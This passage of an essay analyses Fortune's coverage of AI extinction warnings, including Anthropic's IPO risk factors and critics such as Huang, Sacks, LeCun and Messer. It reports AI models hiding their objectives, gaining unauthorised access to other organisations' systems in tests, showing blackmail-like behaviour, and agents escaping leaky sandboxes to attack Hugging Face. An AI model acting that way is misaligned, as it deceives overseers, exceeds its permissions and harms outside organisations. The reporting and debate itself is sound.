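- Models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it harder for Anthropic to measure how well aligned they are.
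- People could misuse the models for cyberattacks or, with possibly worse results, in biology.

### What a risk factor is for

These warnings appear in a section called "Risk Factors", where the US Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules (Item 105 of Regulation S-K) require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares speculative or risky. "Material" roughly means important to a reasonable investor. The section also protects the company, because the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a prospectus misstates or omits a material fact. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include a danger and little reason to leave it out. Anthropic's risk factors run to about 94 pages, and the rule requires a summary when the section is longer than 15.

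The rule does not require a probability. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its likelihood and its size. Bengio's argument about a 1% chance of extinction is similar. A company might therefore have to disclose a very unlikely disaster if it would be bad enough, and the phrase "could pose" covers both a one-in-ten-thousand chance and a one-in-ten chance.

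The filing's warning gives no probability, but Nolan's article puts Amodei's "p(doom)" at 10% to 25% and defines it as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei gave his original estimate in a 2023 interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*. It was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation, and it included harm from people who misuse AI. Many such disasters would leave survivors, so Nolan's definition makes him sound more certain of extinction than he was. He has since argued against thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what people do.

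The disclosure isn't proof of sincerity either. Hubinger and others had already warned of extinction in public, and leaving those warnings out of the prospectus might have looked like an omission. A well-advised company would have filed much the same paragraph whether or not its leaders were terrified. The shares that Coxon gave up are better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe than the filing is.

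Extinction is also an odd risk for an investor to price, since it would make every other share worthless too. Lesser disasters matter more to someone choosing between Anthropic and another company, because a shareholder could survive one and still lose the investment. Nolan picked out a good example from the filing, which warns that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm.

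### Nolan and Axios on the same filing

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, began with the same phrase about humanity and was just as struck by it. Nolan gave much more room to politics than Mills did, especially to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had designated it a supply-chain risk. The company was still fighting the designation in court, and Nolan reported its warning that customers might delay purchases or stay away. For an investor, this is a more immediate danger than extinction, and the headline lists both alongside Amodei's reputation.

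Mills focused on whether Anthropic can control what it sells. Anthropic disclosed in the filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests, and that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. This partly answers SOC Investment Group's complaint, since investors could now read about incidents missing from the June draft. Mills also quoted Anthropic's admission that capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The admission is close to Coxon's accusation, but it comes from the company itself, which could be sued if it misled anyone.

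Mills wrote that every company going public must list its risks. Nolan wrote that most companies warn about competition, regulation and the economy. That comparison makes Anthropic's filing look unusual but doesn't explain why a company would volunteer such a warning. The Axios article is the more useful of the two on control and the law, and it's also much shorter.

### After the sale

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Nine days later, Nolan reported that the company had ended its first day worth about $1.76 trillion and had since fallen closer to $1 trillion. It isn't possible to tell from those figures how much weight investors gave to the warnings. Many people bought the shares after Anthropic had warned them about extinction, and the later fall could have had many causes.

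On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Adler, who now helps run an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that many researchers he knew, whom he didn't name, thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic wanted to make safety something AI companies compete on, and that it remained true to its vision. The spokesperson didn't address Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

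## How did Nolan present those who reject the warnings?

In June 2025, at a press briefing in Paris, someone asked Jensen Huang about a forecast of Amodei's, that within five years AI might take over as many as half of the office jobs in which people start their careers. Huang replied that he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. Nolan reported three charges:

- Amodei believes AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it.
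- He believes it is so expensive that nobody else should.
- He believes it is powerful enough to put everyone out of work, which is supposedly why Anthropic should be "the only company building it".

These charges amount to one accusation, that Amodei wants the field to himself. Huang had been asked about jobs, and the rest of his answer was about them. He said some would disappear but many new ones would appear, because companies that become more productive hire more people. Nolan separated the charges from the remarks on jobs with a paragraph about Amodei's fears of bioweapons and of humanity losing control. That paragraph is fair background, but a quick reader could think Huang had answered those fears too.

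Huang's one argument about safety was that companies should develop AI openly. "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe," he said. Outsiders who can examine a model may find faults that its maker missed or hid. Amodei called open source a "red herring" in a podcast interview that Lichtenberg reported seven weeks later. He argued that large language models are opaque, because someone who downloads one gets billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. That's true, but researchers can still run experiments on a downloaded model, so openness helps more than Amodei allowed. Bengio made a better objection, that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

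Anthropic told Nolan that Amodei had never claimed only Anthropic could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard for all developers, including Anthropic. This is a good answer to the first charge, since a disclosure rule doesn't stop anyone from building. Amodei was angrier in the podcast, calling the accusation "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard". He said he wanted AI's benefits quickly because his father had died of an illness that became mostly curable a few years later. He also dismissed the gloomier view that nobody can build AI safely as "nonsense".

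Nvidia and Anthropic both had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it gains when more people build AI. At its conference in Paris, it had just announced a partnership with the French start-up Mistral, and Huang promised Europeans more than 20 "AI factories". Nolan reported this without connecting it to Huang's argument for spreading AI development more widely. Anthropic supported controls on chip exports, which hold back its Chinese rivals and cost Nvidia sales. Nvidia accused Anthropic of lobbying for "regulatory capture", or getting the government to write rules that favour one's own business.

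### Objections to regulation

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the same accusation in October 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, quoted his claim that Anthropic had "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Sacks also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down and could make the country lose its race with China. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Nolan noted that his investment firm had put money into it.

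The next day Nolan reported the public call to prohibit superintelligence and quoted no one who opposed it. Sacks's argument about China would have been just as relevant to that story.

By September 2026 the dispute had spread to most of the industry's leaders. In the newsletter of 17 September, Nolan put Amodei and Altman on one side and Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the other. Huang said that safety and speed don't conflict and that the industry needs no new laws. Zuckerberg argued that people won't use AI agents that act against their wishes, so the market will reward companies that build trustworthy ones, and that companies whose systems cause harm will face lawsuits. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent by several months to work on security and safety.

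This argument works much better for faults that customers notice than for a catastrophe, whose victims may never have been customers. Hugging Face, for example, didn't choose to have OpenAI's agents break into it. A company also can't pay more in damages than it is worth, and extinction would leave nobody to sue. Zuckerberg's case also assumes that companies can build aligned systems once they have enough reason to. Anthropic has strong reasons to align a superintelligence but, by Hubinger's account, still has no plan for doing so.

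Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objected to who would write the rules. It warned that a safety regime built around a few dominant American companies could become "a cartel by any other name", especially if the government exempted them from competition law. But its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wanted compulsory transparency and independent testing, and its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Nolan "we absolutely need regulation". Cohere has an interest here as well, because it competes with American companies. It could also benefit from Gomez's warning, which Nolan had reported in June, that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk.

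Nolan's interview with Pineau is the most useful part of the newsletter because Pineau doesn't fit neatly into either of the two sides Nolan had just described. Pineau distrusts Amodei's plan but supports regulation, so readers can't infer someone's view of the danger from their view of the plan. Nolan also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk had each contacted Trump to oppose an industry-funded oversight body proposed by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The three men worried that it would give more power to the leading laboratories, and Trump didn't go ahead with it. That dispute is also about power, and someone who expected a catastrophe could take either side.

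### Effective altruism as a target

Six days later, Nolan and a colleague wrote about a campaign against the people who give the warnings. Effective altruism is a movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to choose the causes where they can do the most good. It grew out of a 2009 pledge to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. Many of its followers now work on AI safety, some at the leading companies.

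Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, collected attacks on effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and one of his under secretaries called the ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Sacks had gone further a year earlier, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was behind the public's dislike of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*.

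Nolan and Forlini wrote, in their own voice, that attacking the movement had become a way to discredit wider worry about AI before it led to legislation. They said the administration was motivated by fear of losing ground to China and fear that a slowdown would hurt a stock market that AI shares had pushed up.

They also gave figures that help explain why the movement is easy to attack. In a 2024 survey, 70% of its members leaned left, about 69% were men, and their average age was 32. The figures have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A better argument is that if many of the people who warn of extinction learned to worry from the same movement, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached that view separately. That is a reason to give more weight to Hinton and Bengio, who made their careers outside the movement, and less to the number of worried employees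 at Anthropic.

The article is weaker on public opinion. Nolan and Forlini said that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the campaign began, but they cited a single Politico poll, which can't show growth. It found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If anti-AI feeling did grow, Coxon's resignation post, which had more than 150 million views in two days, is a more likely cause than anything the Pentagon wrote.

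Trump's officials aren't the only critics of effective altruism to appear in Fortune. In *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, Scharpf (2026) attacked the movement from an international development perspective and reminded its followers that they hadn't invented cost-effective philanthropy. Even if this criticism of the movement's approach to charity is entirely right, the danger from AI could still be as large as the movement believes.

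### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

The charge that warning of extinction is good advertising deserves the most attention of the objections to the motives of those who give the warnings, because companies do gain when customers and investors think their products are powerful. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, made the case in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), published in Fortune's commentary section.

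He argued that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and need to believe they are buying something extraordinary, and that nothing is more extraordinary than a technology that could end civilisation. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he wrote. He thought the warnings helped to sell AI whether or not anyone intended it, but he didn't accuse anyone of lying and thought the risks could still be real.

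Amodei had already denied that his warnings were meant as marketing or would work as marketing. In February 2026 he told the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath, on Kamath's podcast, that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest". Angelo (2026) reported the remark in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, a news article mostly about the concentration of power. In the same interview, though, Amodei compared AI to a tsunami so close that "we can see it on the horizon", which is frightening but also flattering to his own product.

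Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is nonsense, called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" because they scare the public and harm the industry. He and Serazio both doubt the companies' story, but they disagree about how it affects sales.

Better evidence could settle part of this. Anthropic's shares have traded since November 2026, so an economist could measure the effect of warnings by comparing how the shares move after a warning and after a product launch. In February, Angelo reported that new Claude tools for sales and finance had set off a trillion-dollar fall in software shares, which hints that a product release can move investors without a warning of danger. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television advertisements for AI found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. Companies that pay for airtime evidently prefer to show everyday uses,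 such as planning a book club. His theory may still hold for investors, who are buying a stake in a company's future rather than help with their email.

Motive is harder to establish. Internal messages would be the best evidence, since they could show an executive who warned of extinction in public laughing about it in private. Costly decisions are the next best. Garfinkle (2026) mentioned one, OpenAI's postponed share sale, in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, an edition of Fortune's deals newsletter, but the sale's timetable had been slipping anyway.

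Support for regulation is usually weak evidence of a company's sincerity, because a scheming company might want it too, but the details of a rule can help. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to back California's SB 53, which requires more transparency from the leading AI companies. A company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would presumably have asked for a law that covered those rivals.

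The biggest weakness of calling the warnings marketing is that this doesn't explain why so many people with nothing to sell give them, though it may well explain why companies are comfortable with such talk. Hinton left Google before he began giving his warnings, and Bengio runs a nonprofit. In 2016, five years before he had a company to promote, Amodei was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents in AI systems.

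### A missing remedy and a missing danger

Fortune's commentary writers found other faults with the warnings. Forlini, a senior AI reporter, responded to Coxon in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026), which Fortune labelled "Commentary". She didn't deny the risk, but she complained that his post was vague, offered no documents or examples, and proposed no law or other remedy.

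Her complaint is fair about Coxon's accusation that two companies were acting irresponsibly, because such an accusation needs an example. But he also made a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and no screenshot could prove that. A warning also doesn't become less likely to be true just because the person giving it has no solution. In any case, Amodei published three steps two days later.

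Garfinkle, who called Coxon's claim "contested", was reminded of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot had become sentient. She wrote that Lemoine had resigned, but Google fired him. The comparison also isn't close, since Google rejected Lemoine's claim while the leader of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed with Coxon.

Stephen Messer, a co-founder of the AI company Collective[i], dismissed extinction altogether. In *The death of humanity* (Messer, 2026), another commentary, he asked whether AI would end humanity and answered "Not this year. Not next year. Not unless we decide we want it." He argued that the people predicting extinction had first predicted mass unemployment, then switched in late 2023 when the jobs survived. His evidence was about employment, namely that American unemployment had stayed between 4.3% and 4.5% and that Anthropic's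 own economists had found no detectable overall rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI.

Messer's best point is about forecasters' track records. He mentioned that radiologists were expected to lose their jobs first but now have more work than they can handle. Hinton is the obvious source of that prediction, since he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Because he was so wrong about radiology, he could also be wrong about extinction.

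But the dates don't fit, because the leaders' one-sentence statement on extinction dates from May 2023 and the letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments came out that March. We also can't tell from jobs figures whether a much more capable system would escape control. Messer answered a question about extinction with evidence on employment, and readers of Nolan's report on Huang could make the opposite mistake. Messer also wrote that people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important, but the same reasoning implies that a man who sells AI needs it to be safe.

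### Who disputes the evidence?

Some researchers object on technical grounds. Fortune had covered LeCun's doubts before Nolan arrived, in Kahn (2023), *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*. LeCun predicted that large language models would be a passing fad. If he had been right, the systems people fear would have had to come from another technology, probably much later. His prediction now looks wrong, since large language models write much of Anthropic's code.

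LeCun had a different argument by the autumn of 2026. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed the summer's hacking on OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain its agents. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do".

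This is a serious objection to the evidence. If bad containment caused the attacks, better engineering might prevent the next ones, and the attacks are weak evidence that machines will turn on people. Yet nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They may have been pursuing a goal people gave them by a method nobody wanted, which is very close to what Hinton fears from subgoals. Forlini also pointed out that an OpenAI safety researcher had named the same security weakness as a main reason AI might do great harm. The two agree about the sandboxes but disagree about whether companies will build good enough ones in time to contain systems that will be better at getting out.

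After discussing the evidence, LeCun called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy", and effective altruism "super toxic". He has his own new AI company, AMI Labs.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works in Paris, also mixed the two. In an interview with the French newspaper Libération, *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and described the worried young people at AI companies as naive and mostly not engineers. That description doesn't fit Coxon, who had trained models at two of those companies. Jordan also said that people who resign claim to give up money but already have their stock options. This is partly true of Coxon, who kept his OpenAI shares but lost his Anthropic ones.

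Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study exaggerated claims about AI, object more calmly. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. They accept that its effects will be large, but object to both utopians and pessimists treating it "akin to a separate species". They think society will absorb AI gradually and can control it by fairly ordinary means. This challenges Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub, because electricity doesn't develop goals of its own. Whether the challenge succeeds depends on how far AI agents that pursue goals still resemble electricity.

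Searches found no article in which Nolan quotes LeCun or Narayanan on these doubts. None of the 58 headlines on four saved pages of Fortune's list of Nolan's work, which cover parts of the period between October 2025 and October 2026, names a technical sceptic. Nolan may well have quoted one in the body of those articles or in one of the hundreds of others. But in the articles on Huang, Sacks, Zuckerberg and Cohere, the opponents Nolan quotes are executives and officials, who argue about jobs, motives and rules. Someone who relied on those articles would learn that powerful people reject the warnings, but little about why a scientist might.
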